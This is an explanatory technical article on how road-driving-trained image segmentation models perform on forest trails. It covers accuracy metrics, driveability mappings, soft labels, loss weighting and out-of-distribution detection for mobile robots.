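# Driving-trained image segmentation on forest trails: accuracy, confidence and out-of-distribution detection for mobile robots

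## What a driving-trained segmentation model does, and what changes on a forest trail

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list. Robots and self-driving cars use it to map what lies ahead, such as road, trees and people, from a camera image. Many publicly available models for outdoor scenes were trained only on images of road driving, typically from Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes. On a forest trail, such a driving-trained model still labels every pixel, because it cannot leave a pixel unlabelled, but it labels fewer of them correctly than on roads, and its confidence can stay high where it is wrong.

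The source domain is the setting the labelled training images come from, and the target domain is the setting where the model is used. A distribution shift is a difference between their images. A pixel, object or whole scene is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data.

### From an image to a label map

*SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that takes an image of H × W pixels with three colour values each. An encoder cuts the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and computes features, which are lists of numbers describing what surrounds each position, at four resolutions from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the original. The coarse features capture wide context, while the fine ones keep detail. A small decoder brings all four to quarter resolution, merges them, and outputs one number per class at each position in an H/4 × W/4 grid. Software then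 enlarges this grid to the size of the image.

These numbers are the logits, raw scores that can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits at a pixel into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The model labels each pixel with the most probable class, and that class's probability is the model's confidence at the pixel.

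Suppose a model with only three classes produces the logits 2.0 for road, 1.0 for terrain and 0.1 for vegetation. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is road and the confidence is 0.66.

Subtracting 5 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A pixel that matches road poorly, and every other class slightly worse, can therefore get the same confidence as a clean patch of asphalt. The probabilities also add up to one over the listed classes, so none is left for "none of these". Both properties are harmless as long as every pixel belongs to a listed class.

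### Measuring accuracy with mIoU

The simplest measure of a label map is the share of pixels with the right label, but this flatters a model wherever one class fills most of the picture. The standard alternative is intersection-over-union (IoU), computed for each class from counts over the whole test set:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

For the class road, TP (true positives) is the number of road pixels labelled road, FP (false positives) is the number of other pixels labelled road, and FN (false negatives) is the number of road pixels given another label. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average of the IoU values for all classes.

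Suppose an image has 90 pixels of vegetation and 10 of road, and a model labels all the vegetation correctly but mislabels 6 of the road pixels as vegetation. Its pixel accuracy is 94%. The IoU is 90/96, or 0.94, for vegetation and 4/10, or 0.40, for road, so the mIoU is 0.67. Pixel accuracy is high even though the model missed most of the road, which is what the robot needs.

Because mIoU weights every class equally, poor results on rare classes can lower it sharply. Jiang, Osteen and colleagues (2020), in *RELLIS-3D Dataset*, trained HRNet+OCR, a segmentation network, on off-road images in which sky, grass, tree and bush make up 94% of the labelled pixels. It reached an IoU of 97% for sky and 90% for grass, but 0% for logs and under 1% for water. Its mIoU was 51.6%, compared with 81.1% for the same design on Cityscapes. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to class imbalance.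 The network was trained and tested on the same kind of scene, so a low off-road mIoU is not by itself evidence of distribution shift.

### Cityscapes, and why robot builders reuse it

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes images taken by a camera behind the windscreen of a car driven through 50 cities in spring, summer and autumn. The team deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined every region in 5,000 of the images, including 2,975 for training, and labelled another 20,000 coarsely. They used 30 classes, of which the benchmark drops the rarest and keeps 19: road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train.

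Eight of the 19 classes are people and vehicles. Only vegetation and terrain cover plants and bare ground. Vegetation means trees, hedges and anything else that grows vertically. Terrain means grass, soil, sand and low spreading plants, in areas "not meant to be driven on". Road means the horizontal surfaces on which cars usually drive, typically bounded by kerbs, rail tracks or parking areas. A dirt track that foresters drive along fits the definition of road because vehicles use it, but it is made of soil, which counts as terrain.

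Anything that fits no class, including animals, is labelled void, which both training and scoring ignore. A person on a horse counts as a rider, but the horse has no class, so horses can appear in training images without the network ever learning a label for them.

The reasons to reuse such a model are mostly practical. Developers publish trained weights (the learned numbers inside the network) for free, and small versions run fast. In 2021, the lightest SegFormer reached 71.9% mIoU on Cityscapes at 48 frames per second, and the heaviest reached 84.0%. Training on forest images would require new labels, and each finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, including quality control. At that rate, one person would need about two and a half working years to label a forest training set as large as the Cityscapes one.

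Off-road labels are also still scarce. Min, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, describe the lack of large off-road datasets as a major bottleneck, though their own has more than 57,000 frames. Free models trained on off-road images now exist, but one trained in a Texan pasture may also be a poor fit for a Bavarian spruce forest. Jiang and colleagues observe that the mix of classes is quite similar across urban datasets but depends heavily on the place in off-road ones.

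### The off-road datasets

Five labelled datasets supply most of the evidence on how segmentation models behave away from roads.

- Freiburg Forest, which the University of Freiburg's *DeepScene* page distributes, holds a few hundred labelled images from a robot on forest trails, with six classes: trail, grass, vegetation, obstacle, sky and void.
- RUGD, by Wigness, Eum and colleagues (2019), in *A RUGD Dataset for Autonomous Navigation and Visual Perception*, has over 7,000 labelled video frames from a small robot exploring trails, creeks, parks and villages.
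- RELLIS-3D has 6,235 labelled images and 20 classes from three unpaved trails on a Texas A&M University campus.
- GOOSE, by Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues (2023), in *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments*, pairs 10,000 labelled images with laser scans, covers all seasons in Germany and uses 64 classes.
- The SAX test set, by Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, has over 700 labelled images from London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands, in falling order of likeness to Cityscapes.

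SAX matches this problem most closely because Williams and colleagues built it to test models whose labels come from Cityscapes. The other datasets include their own training images, and researchers often use them to train off-road models from the start.

### What changes on a trail

City streets have kerbs and painted lines to mark their edges. Forest trails have neither, and Mortimer and Maehlisch (2024), in *Survey on Datasets for Perception in Unstructured Outdoor Environments*, note that the edge of the driving surface is hard to find without markings. Grass thins out into soil over half a metre or so, and annotators have to choose where to draw the boundary. Jiang and colleagues found that these indefinite boundaries were hard for both the human labellers and the networks. Some of the error at the edge of a trail is therefore disagreement about the right answer, which a better model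 cannot remove.

A trail also looks different from the roads in driving images, which are mostly smooth, grey and wide. It is brown, littered with leaves and often the same colour as the ground beside it. If the network relies on colour and texture, it is more likely to label the trail as terrain than as road. Cityscapes defines terrain as ground not meant for driving, so a planner that applies this definition strictly will not drive on the trail, even when it is the only path.

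Plants cause a different difficulty because they grow into a trail, whereas in a city they stand beside the route. Valada, Oliveira and colleagues point out in *Deep Multispectral Semantic Scene Understanding of Forested Environments using Multimodal Fusion* that a forest robot can push through tall grass or a bush but has to avoid boulders and tree trunks. Cityscapes labels both bushes and tree trunks as vegetation, so even a perfect label map would not separate them. According to Cityscapes' *dataset overview*, a labelled foreground object also never has holes, so whatever shows through the leaves of a tree counts as tree. Under that rule, a clear path seen through thin twigs would be labelled vegetation.

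The camera often sits lower than on a car, though this depends on the robot. Mortimer and Maehlisch list camera heights of 0.25 m for RUGD, 0.97 m for RELLIS-3D, 1.57 m for GOOSE and 1.66 m for Freiburg Forest. The GOOSE camera looks out through the windscreen of a converted Volkswagen. On level ground, anything taller than the camera rises above the horizon in the image. With the camera at 0.25 m, that includes a tuft of grass, which hides the trail behind it.

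Camera position also matters because road usually appears in the same part of a driving image. In a control experiment, Cordts and colleagues ignored the image and predicted, at each position in the frame, the class most frequent there in the training data. This scored 10% mIoU across all classes, but 80% IoU for road. Training on such images therefore rewards a network for labelling the lower middle of the frame as road almost regardless of what is there. How much a given network does this has to be measured. But when a robot pitches over roots or turns off the path into a thicket, its view shifts every few seconds, and the path doesn't stay in the same part of the frame.

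The light is also different under trees, where sun through gaps in the canopy puts bright patches and hard shadows on a single surface. Valada and colleagues recorded on three separate days to capture different shadows and sun angles, and found that segmentation from ordinary colour images was detailed but easily degraded by changes in lighting. Even within Cityscapes, a test network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, which Cordts and colleagues attribute to softer light under autumn cloud. Wigness and colleagues identify blurred frames as another off-road problem.

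### Unfamiliar appearance and missing classes

Williams and colleagues divide the uncertainty that distribution shift causes into two components. The first comes from known classes with an unfamiliar appearance. A gnarled oak filling half the frame is still vegetation, so the model has a correct label available even if it chooses another. The second comes from objects that belong to none of the model's classes. Their example is a horse standing on a road in the New Forest. If the model labels the horse as something static, the robot may drive on. If it picks some other moving class, the software that predicts motion will use the wrong class for its prediction.

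The two kinds of error have different remedies. More varied labelled images reduce errors on the oak, but they don't help with the horse unless someone adds a class for it, because a network with 19 classes can only assign a pixel to one of them. A system can still detect that the pixel fits none of the 19.

The line between the two depends on how one reads the class definitions. Williams and colleagues count gravel roads among the things Cityscapes does not define, so they score any label on a gravel road as an error. But cars do usually drive on gravel roads, and a robot builder could fairly call them roads with an unfamiliar surface. Under that reading, the same model would score better on the same image.

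A robot's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intended it to work safely. Cityscapes covers daytime streets in good or moderate weather, so it provides no evidence that a robot relying on it alone will perceive a shaded trail correctly. Outdoor conditions can also change during a single run. Williams and colleagues argue that robots must therefore be able to check whether they are still inside their ODD.

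### Three detection tasks that are easy to confuse

Such a check needs an uncertainty score, which is any number computed per pixel or per image that should be higher where the model is likely to be wrong. The simplest is one minus the confidence. Researchers test these scores on three tasks that often have similar names.

| Task | What gets a score | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|---|
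| Misclassification detection | each pixel | a wrongly labelled pixel | a correctly labelled pixel |
| Unknown-object detection | each pixel | a pixel on an object outside the class list | a pixel on a listed class |
| Scene-level OOD detection | each image | an image from an unfamiliar setting | an image from a setting like the training data |

Mislabelled pixels, unknown objects and unfamiliar scenes do not always occur together, so detecting each is a separate task. On a Stuttgart street, a network may confuse road and sidewalk along a worn kerb, although neither the objects nor the scene is new. In a beech wood, it may correctly label nearly every pixel as vegetation, although the scene is far from anything in Cityscapes. A deer on a city street is an unknown object in a familiar scene, and it covers so few pixels that averaging an uncertainty score over the full image would probably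 hide it.

A score that does well on one task can therefore do badly on another, and the robot needs different scores at different times. Finding wrong pixels helps a planner steer around doubtful ground, while recognising an unfamiliar scene helps the robot decide whether to trust the camera at all. Williams and colleagues evaluate misclassification detection. They count any label the model gives to a pixel from an unlisted class as an error, so unknown objects appear in their results as wrong pixels.

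All three tasks are evaluated with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. Cases that score above a chosen threshold are flagged. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases flagged. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

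Suppose three wrong pixels have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct pixels have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong pixel with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong pixel has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Williams and colleagues instead treat accurate pixels as the positive cases and use certainty as the score. Reversing both the positive class and the score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

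AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, so it is useful for comparing a street where few pixels are wrong with a trail where many are. But it does not show what share of flagged pixels are real errors, which the robot's operator will notice. If a threshold flags 90% of wrong pixels and 10% of correct ones, nine in ten flagged pixels are real errors when half of all pixels are wrong, but only about one in six are when 2% are wrong.

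## Translating the labels and measuring the errors on forest trails

Whether a label counts as an error depends on what the robot needs from it. "Terrain" is arguably a correct label for a dirt path, but it can leave the robot with nowhere to drive. If a driving-trained model labels a mown verge as road, the label is wrong, but a robot with tracks can still drive there. Anyone using such a model on a robot therefore has to translate its classes into places the robot can and can't go before counting the errors that affect its driving.

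### What the Cityscapes classes mean on a dirt path

The labels road, sidewalk, terrain and vegetation cover almost all the ground and plants that a forest robot sees. The definitions that Cordts and colleagues wrote for their annotators place a dirt path somewhere between road and terrain. A waymarked footpath could also count as sidewalk, defined as a surface designated for pedestrians or cyclists, although the definition describes a kerb or posts separating it from a road.

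A track that walkers and timber lorries share all day fits best in another class, ground, which annotators used for mixed areas and for flat surfaces that are hard to classify. But ground is not one of the 19 benchmark classes, so a standard Cityscapes model cannot output it.

Driveability avoids much of this argument because it describes how suitable a surface is for the robot to drive on, whatever kind of object it is. Humblot-Renaux, Marchegiani and colleagues (2022), in *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy*, divide it into three levels. Preferable ground is where they expect the robot to drive, such as a paved road or a path. Possible ground is passable but not a first choice, such as grass or sand. Impossible areas are those the robot cannot reach, such as the sky, or must always avoid.

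Humblot-Renaux (2021), in *Where can I go?*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper, lists the level of every class. For the 19 Cityscapes classes, the list comes to this:

| Level | Cityscapes classes | What they may cover on a trail |
|---|---|---|
| Preferable | road | the trail, if the model labels it as road |
| Possible | sidewalk, terrain | the trail, short grass, bare soil |
| Impossible | vegetation, sky, person, rider, and the 12 classes for vehicles, buildings and street furniture | trees, bushes, tall grass, walkers |

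The simplest way to apply the mapping is to look up the level of the most probable class. Humblot-Renaux adds up the probabilities of all the classes in each level and picks the level with the largest total. If a pixel gets 0.35 for road, 0.30 for terrain, 0.20 for sidewalk and 0.15 for vegetation, the lookup gives preferable, because road is the most probable class. The sums give possible, because terrain and sidewalk total 0.50. Adding is also more cautious when a model spreads its probability thinly over many classes, because 16 of the 19 classes are impossible and that level tends to get the largest total.

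### Terrain, tall grass and leaf litter

A path labelled as terrain becomes possible under this mapping, so the robot can at least move. But the grass beside the path is also labelled as terrain, so the planner does not favour the path and may cut across the grass. Moving terrain up to preferable does not help, because any mapping puts surfaces with the same label in the same category.

The right driveability level for a surface also depends on the setting and the robot. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that a dirt path may be the preferable route in a forest but a poor choice in a city, and that a sidewalk suits a robot built for pedestrian areas better than it suits a car. Their mapping gives each class the same level regardless of such context. An operator could switch to a forest mapping in a few minutes if the model outputs object classes, but a network trained directly on driveability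 levels would need retraining.

Tall grass could count as terrain, which includes grass, or as vegetation, which includes plants that grow upwards. The robot may enter the grass if the model labels it as terrain, but will treat it as an obstacle if the model labels it as vegetation. Neither label is right for every robot, because a heavy one can push through grass that would stop a small one.

*OFFSEG* (Viswanath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) divides vegetation more finely. It groups the classes of RELLIS-3D and RUGD into sky, traversable, non-traversable and obstacle, with grass as traversable, bushes as non-traversable, and trees and logs as obstacles. This works because annotators of those datasets labelled grass, bushes and trees separately. An earlier version of the driveability paper, by Humblot-Renaux, Marchegiani and colleagues (2021), notes that some datasets put all vegetation in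 one class. With a Cityscapes model, letting the robot enter vegetation so that it can cross tall grass would also let it drive into tree trunks. It is safer to keep vegetation labelled impossible and accept that the robot will sometimes refuse a passable route.

None of the Cityscapes definitions mentions fallen leaves. A street under leaves is still a road, so leaf litter should arguably take the label of whatever lies beneath it, but on a trail an annotator often cannot see what that is. The closest class in the off-road datasets is probably RUGD's mulch, which Viswanath and colleagues count as traversable. "Possible" is a reasonable level for litter, since leaves can hide a root or a hole. But a Cityscapes model has no litter class to map to that level, so it will label litter as road, terrain or something else, depending on what the texture resembles. A robot builder can only find out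 which by checking images from the trail.

Pooling classes also changes the score, because most confusions between one kind of ground and another no longer count as errors. Viswanath and colleagues report 80.82% mIoU for HRNet+OCR on RELLIS-3D with four classes, and warn that this cannot be compared with the same design's score on the original classes.

### A Cityscapes model on Freiburg Forest

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used SegNet, an older and simpler network than SegFormer. They trained it to predict all 30 original classes from greyscale Cityscapes images shrunk to 240 × 480 pixels. Then they mapped its output to the three levels and tested it on 366 images from Freiburg Forest without further training.

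To measure the errors, they gave the levels ranks: 1 for impossible, 2 for possible and 3 for preferable. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) over $N$ labelled pixels is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}(\hat{r}_p - r_p)^2}$$

where $r_p$ is the true rank of pixel $p$ and $\hat{r}_p$ is the predicted one. Confusing trail with grass adds 1 to the sum. Confusing trail with a tree adds 4.

They compared this model with two others on Cityscapes and three datasets not used to train any of the models. KITTI has 200 images of ordinary city driving. WildDash has 4,256 images of difficult driving scenes from more than 100 countries.

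| Training | Cityscapes | KITTI | Freiburg Forest | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, object classes | 0.210 | 0.353 | 0.660 | 0.491 |
| Cityscapes, driveability levels | 0.207 | 0.317 | 0.491 | 0.402 |
| Eight mixed datasets, driveability levels | 0.226 | 0.304 | 0.258 | 0.380 |

The object model's squared error was about ten times as high in the forest as on Cityscapes. RMSE alone does not show what went wrong, but the thesis also gives the model's accuracy, precision and recall. For each level, recall is the share of pixels truly at that level that the model assigns to it, and precision is the share of pixels the model assigns to that level that truly belong there.

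The model labelled 69.53% of the forest pixels correctly. Its recall was 92.53% for impossible, 4.37% for possible and 94.54% for preferable. Precision for preferable was 27.45%. Together with the other precision figures, these numbers almost fix the full table of confusions. Worked out from them, it looks roughly like this, in percent of all labelled pixels:

| True level | Labelled impossible | Labelled possible | Labelled preferable |
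|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (trees, bushes, sky, obstacles) | 60 | 1 | 4 |
| Possible (grass) | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| Preferable (trail) | under 1 | under 1 | 9 |

The model correctly labelled nearly all of the trail as preferable. Its main error was to give about seven in ten grass pixels the same label. A robot following this output would have stayed clear of most trees but would have had little information about where the trail ended. Humblot-Renaux saw the same error in the predicted images, where the Cityscapes model marked a wide path across most of the frame and little "possible" ground, much as in the street scenes it was trained on.

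Here the model labels terrain as trail, although one might expect it to label a brown, leafy trail as terrain. Greyscale input may be part of the reason, since it contains no information about the trail's brown colour.

Given the shares in the table, a program that labelled every pixel impossible would have an RMSE of about 0.79 on these images. The Cityscapes model's RMSE was not much better, at 0.660.

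### What the driveability training changed

The middle model in the comparison was trained on the same city images but learned the three levels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took the trained object network, replaced its last layer with a three-output layer, and continued training with soft labels and a weighted loss. The forest error fell from 0.660 to 0.491.

Several things changed at once, so the drop does not show which of them helped. In the thesis, Humblot-Renaux retrained the object network on the three levels with ordinary labels and an unweighted loss, and its accuracy on Freiburg Forest stayed practically the same, at 69.46%. Switching to three outputs therefore did little by itself, and the soft labels and weighting more likely explain the gain. Training on the three levels from scratch, without learning objects first, lowered accuracy to 63.72% and obstacle recall to 84.76%.

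The mixed-data model had the lowest forest error, 0.258. It was trained on eight datasets: Cityscapes and three other road-driving datasets; IDD, which covers Indian traffic and rural scenes; and the off-road datasets RUGD, YCOR and TAS500. Because the datasets differ greatly in size, each batch contained one image from each, which raised the share of off-road images from about 15% of the collection to three-eighths of each batch.

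Mapping all labels to driveability made it possible to combine the eight datasets, which use different class lists. Freiburg Forest was not among them, so the result shows that the model can handle a forest it has never seen. But the training data included off-road scenes, so this is no longer a driving-trained model. It also learned from more than ten times as many images as the Cityscapes models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of off-road scenes from the effect of more data. Training on the mixture slightly raised the error on Cityscapes, from 0.207 to 0.226.

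Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried dividing the scene into only two levels. On Freiburg Forest, the RMSE was 0.310 for path against everything else, 0.445 for free space against obstacles, and 0.284 for three levels trained in the same ordinary way. This comparison is biased towards three levels because the two-level models used only ranks 1 and 3, so each of their errors counted as a jump of two ranks. The example images are better evidence for using three levels. In open areas, the path model marked nothing as drivable, while the free-space model rated all ground as equally drivable.

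### Soft ordinal labels

An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. This is called one-hot labelling, and it makes all mistakes equally bad. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead spread some of the probability over the wrong levels, with more going to the nearer ones. For a pixel with true rank $r_t$, the label for the level with rank $r_i$ is

$$y_i = \frac{e^{-\phi(r_t, r_i)}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\phi(r_t, r_k)}}, \qquad \phi(r_t, r_i) = (\ln r_i - \ln r_t)^2$$

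With ranks 1, 2 and 3, this gives the following labels:

| True level | Impossible | Possible | Preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Possible | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Preferable | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The logarithm puts "possible" closer to "preferable" than to "impossible". The reasoning is that human annotators rarely hesitate over whether something is an obstacle, but often hesitate over whether ground is good or merely passable.

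Training then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label $y$ and the network's probabilities $\hat{y}$:

$$L = \sum_i y_i \ln\frac{y_i}{\hat{y}_i}$$

The loss is zero when the network's output matches the correct soft label. If the network outputs exactly the soft label of a wrong level, the loss reported in the thesis is 0.45 for an obstacle predicted as preferable and 0.41 for a trail predicted as impossible. Confusing trail with grass gives a loss of only about 0.05.

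Training therefore does little to teach the network where a trail ends and grass begins. When Humblot-Renaux trained and tested on Freiburg Forest, soft labels lowered the IoU for preferable ground from 81.45% to 77.67% and raised it slightly for impossible areas, from 93.85% to 94.26%. This is probably a good tradeoff for a robot that can cross grass, but it is a bad one for a robot that must stay on a narrow path beside a bog.

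Soft labels also change how confidence should be interpreted. A network that learned them perfectly would have a confidence of only 0.47 on a clear stretch of trail, so a threshold chosen for an ordinary model would flag the whole stretch.

### Weighting the loss towards nearby ground

The weighting scheme makes some pixels count for more in training. The weight of a pixel at position $p$ is

$$w(p) = h(p)\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d(p)}{1 + \beta\,(1 - h(p)^2)^2}\right)\right]$$

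Here $h(p)$ is the pixel's vertical position, from 0 at the top of the image to 1 at the bottom, and $d(p)$ is its distance in pixels from the nearest boundary between levels. The constant $\beta$ is 30. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then rescale the weights to a range of 0 to 10.

In the bottom row, a pixel three pixels from a boundary has a weight of 1 − e⁻³, or 0.95, before rescaling. Halfway up the image, the denominator grows to almost 18 and the weight falls to 0.08. Blurred outlines in the distance therefore count much less than errors on the ground in front of the robot.

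Height in the image is a crude proxy for distance. A branch hanging just in front of the camera may appear near the top of the frame, where its weight is close to zero. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call the height term a naive placeholder for depth data.

They tested the soft labels and the weighting on the mixed-data model. These are the results for Freiburg Forest:

| Training | Obstacle recall | Obstacle recall, weighted | Trail precision | Errors of two levels | RMSE |
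|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 94.15% | 89.98% | 85.19% | 1.75% | 0.284 |
| Soft labels | 96.12% | 94.07% | 80.38% | 0.50% | 0.269 |
| Soft labels and weighting | 97.57% | 96.98% | 86.29% | 0.69% | 0.258 |

"Obstacle" here means everything at the impossible level. The weighted column uses the same weights as training, so it mostly measures pixels low in the image and away from edges. The share of these pixels that the model missed fell from about 10% to 3%. The "errors of two levels" column gives the share of misclassified pixels that confuse impossible with preferable, which the paper calls mistake severity. Based on the confusion table above, this share is roughly 14% for the Cityscapes object model.

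The benefit of weighting is less certain than it appears from the table. In the single-dataset experiments in Humblot-Renaux's thesis, which used one-hot labels, weighting raised weighted accuracy by 0.11 percentage points on Freiburg Forest and lowered it by the same amount on Cityscapes.

### Colour against greyscale

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose greyscale input after training separate networks on colour and greyscale versions of the same images. On familiar kinds of scenes, the Cityscapes object model had slightly higher obstacle recall in colour, with 99.51% against 98.91% in greyscale on Cityscapes and 99.30% against 97.96% on KITTI. On Freiburg Forest, greyscale did better, with 92.53% against 89.11% in colour, which means it missed almost a third fewer obstacle pixels.

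They attribute this to colour networks learning to link colours with classes, such as dark grey with road and bright red with cars. These links help in cities but may fail elsewhere, such as on the brown paths of Freiburg Forest. The mixed-data model followed the same pattern, with obstacle recall on Freiburg Forest rising from 91.55% in colour to 94.11% in greyscale.

The explanation is plausible, but the test does not measure it directly, because the brown-path example concerns the trail and the reported figures are for obstacles. A network can also raise its obstacle recall by labelling more of the image "impossible", and the comparison includes no precision figures to rule this out. Each network has only one result, with no repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much of the 3.4-point gap is chance. It is also unclear whether larger and newer networks depend on colour as much.

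Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained their greyscale networks on greyscale images, so the result does not show that robot builders should feed greyscale images to a published colour model. Doing so would introduce another distribution shift, because that model was trained on colour images.

### Scoring by type of error

RMSE takes the size of an error into account but ignores its direction. Labelling a tree trunk as preferable counts the same as labelling the trail as impossible, although the first may cause a crash and the second makes the robot stop. Several small errors can also give the same RMSE as one large error. In an image of 100 pixels, one trunk pixel labelled as preferable gives an RMSE of 0.2, and so do four trail pixels labelled as grass.

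One remedy is to set a cost for each kind of confusion and average the costs over all pixels:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p c(r_p, \hat{r}_p)$$

Suppose a builder gives a weight of 10 to an obstacle labelled preferable, 5 to an obstacle labelled possible, and 1 to any other error. With the confusion table for the Cityscapes model, the severity-weighted error is about 0.70. More than half of it comes from the 4% of pixels where the model labelled an obstacle as preferable. Judged by plain accuracy, errors on grass would have looked like the main problem. The weights are a judgement about a particular robot, so the builder should fix them before comparing models and publish the confusion table alongside the result.

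Pixel accuracy can improve even when a model gets worse at segmenting obstacles. In the thesis, Humblot-Renaux tested an earlier mixed-data model on Lost and Found, a dataset of roads with small objects lying on them. Adding the loss weighting raised pixel accuracy from 89.58% to 91.20% but lowered the IoU for obstacles from 41.16% to 39.19%. The obstacles cover so few pixels that better results on the road outweighed worse results on objects a vehicle could hit.

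Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute such failures to a conflict in the training. The network has to ignore shadows, manholes and lane markings, which are flat, but detect small objects that may look much like them in a single image. On WildDash, their model missed ducks on the road. Patches of sunlight, dark leaves and stones pose the same problem on a forest trail.

Scores for separate kinds of terrain can also reverse a ranking based on overall accuracy. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) groups the RELLIS-3D classes into smooth, rough, bumpy, forbidden, obstacle and background. OCRNet, trained on off-road images, had a higher overall accuracy than SegFormer (86.95% against 85.37%) but a much lower IoU on bumpy ground (27.76% against 53.35%). SegFormer would therefore be the better choice for a robot that tips over easily.

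### Scoring by distance and by site

Nearby errors matter more because the robot has to respond immediately to what is two metres ahead, whereas it will get a better view of something 20 metres away. On a forest trail, an average over the full image also tends to overstate the model's accuracy. When Humblot-Renaux trained on Freiburg Forest, accuracy was 94.30% over all pixels and 93.68% when weighted towards nearby ground. On Cityscapes, the weighted accuracy was higher, at 97.24% against 96.91%. The thesis attributes the difference to the layout of the scenes, because distant parts of a forest image are mostly uniform sky and foliage, and the ambiguous ground is close to the camera.

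If the robot has a laser scanner or stereo camera, a tester can sort pixels by measured distance. Without one, the image row gives an estimate. On level ground, a ground pixel that lies $v$ rows below the horizon is at distance

$$Z = \frac{f\,c}{v}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $c$ is the camera's height. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a camera at 1 metre, ground 2 metres away appears 300 rows below the horizon, and ground 20 metres away appears 30 rows below it. The estimate fails when the robot pitches or the trail slopes. One sensible boundary between "near" and "far" is the robot's stopping distance, because beyond it the robot still has time to correct a mistake.

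The lowest image rows are worth checking separately for any model trained on Cityscapes, because part of the recording car is visible at the bottom of every Cityscapes image. Humblot-Renaux found that the thesis model had missed some large nearby obstacles, and suggests that the visible car may teach a network to ignore objects directly in front of the camera.

Scores should also be reported separately for each recording site. Hundreds of frames from one trail share the same soil, plants and weather, so a score on them is little evidence of how well a model will do on another trail. The thesis lists Freiburg Forest as three days of recording in a single area, so the 0.660 is in effect a result for one forest. Williams and colleagues' SAX test set has separate images from London, the New Forest and Scotland, which allows a comparison between sites.

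Even models trained off-road can fail at a new site in ways that the average score doesn't show. Viswanath and colleagues trained BiSeNetV2, a fast segmentation network, on RUGD and tested it on images from their own campus in Bhopal, India. Its mIoU over the four pooled classes fell modestly, from 80.17% to 74.38%, but its IoU for obstacles fell from 90.20% to 66.58%.

Performance on a single surface can also drop when the site changes. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026), every learned method in the comparison did poorly on bare dirt when tested on Spot, a four-legged robot. The training dirt came from a pathway and the test dirt from a playground, where it looked like sand. A model trained on dirt trails in one forest may do just as poorly on dirt trails in another.

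### Tests of other driving-trained models

The closest test of other networks is in *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (Alves Ferreira Neto, 2022), which ran four published Cityscapes models on images from unpaved roads near Salvador, Brazil, and from an off-road track built to resemble an open-pit mine. The test used only the classes that both settings share: road, car, person and background. For comparison, the last row gives the best network that Alves Ferreira Neto trained on images from the same places.

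| Model | Road IoU | Car IoU | Person IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 63.22% | 44.25% | 54.12% | 57.83% |
| DeepLab, MobileNetV2 | 59.39% | 9.03% | 3.57% | 31.46% |
| DeepLab, Xception-65 | 65.92% | 46.10% | 52.54% | 55.68% |
| DeepLab, Xception-71 | 63.09% | 55.30% | 8.66% | 47.99% |
| CMSNet-M2, trained locally | 96.51% | 78.74% | 75.89% | 86.98% |

Some of the gap on roads may come from different definitions of a road, since the Brazilian labels had to cover ground with no marked edge. Different definitions cannot explain the results for people, who are the same class everywhere. PSPNet and the Xception-71 version of DeepLab were almost equal on roads, yet one had an IoU of 54% for people and the other under 9%. A builder who chose between them by road IoU alone could end up with a robot that rarely detects pedestrians.

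These networks date from 2017 and 2018, and the sites were dirt roads and a test track, not forest trails. Newer driving-trained networks may well do better than SegNet did, but there appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that runs them on labelled trail images and reports errors by driveability level.

There is also little related work. *Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors* (November 2026) deals with zero-shot segmentation, in which a model labels a kind of scene without having trained on labelled examples of it. It describes off-road research on this problem as very limited and names only one earlier work that addresses it specifically. It also reports that large general-purpose vision models do worse off-road because most of their training images show structured scenes.

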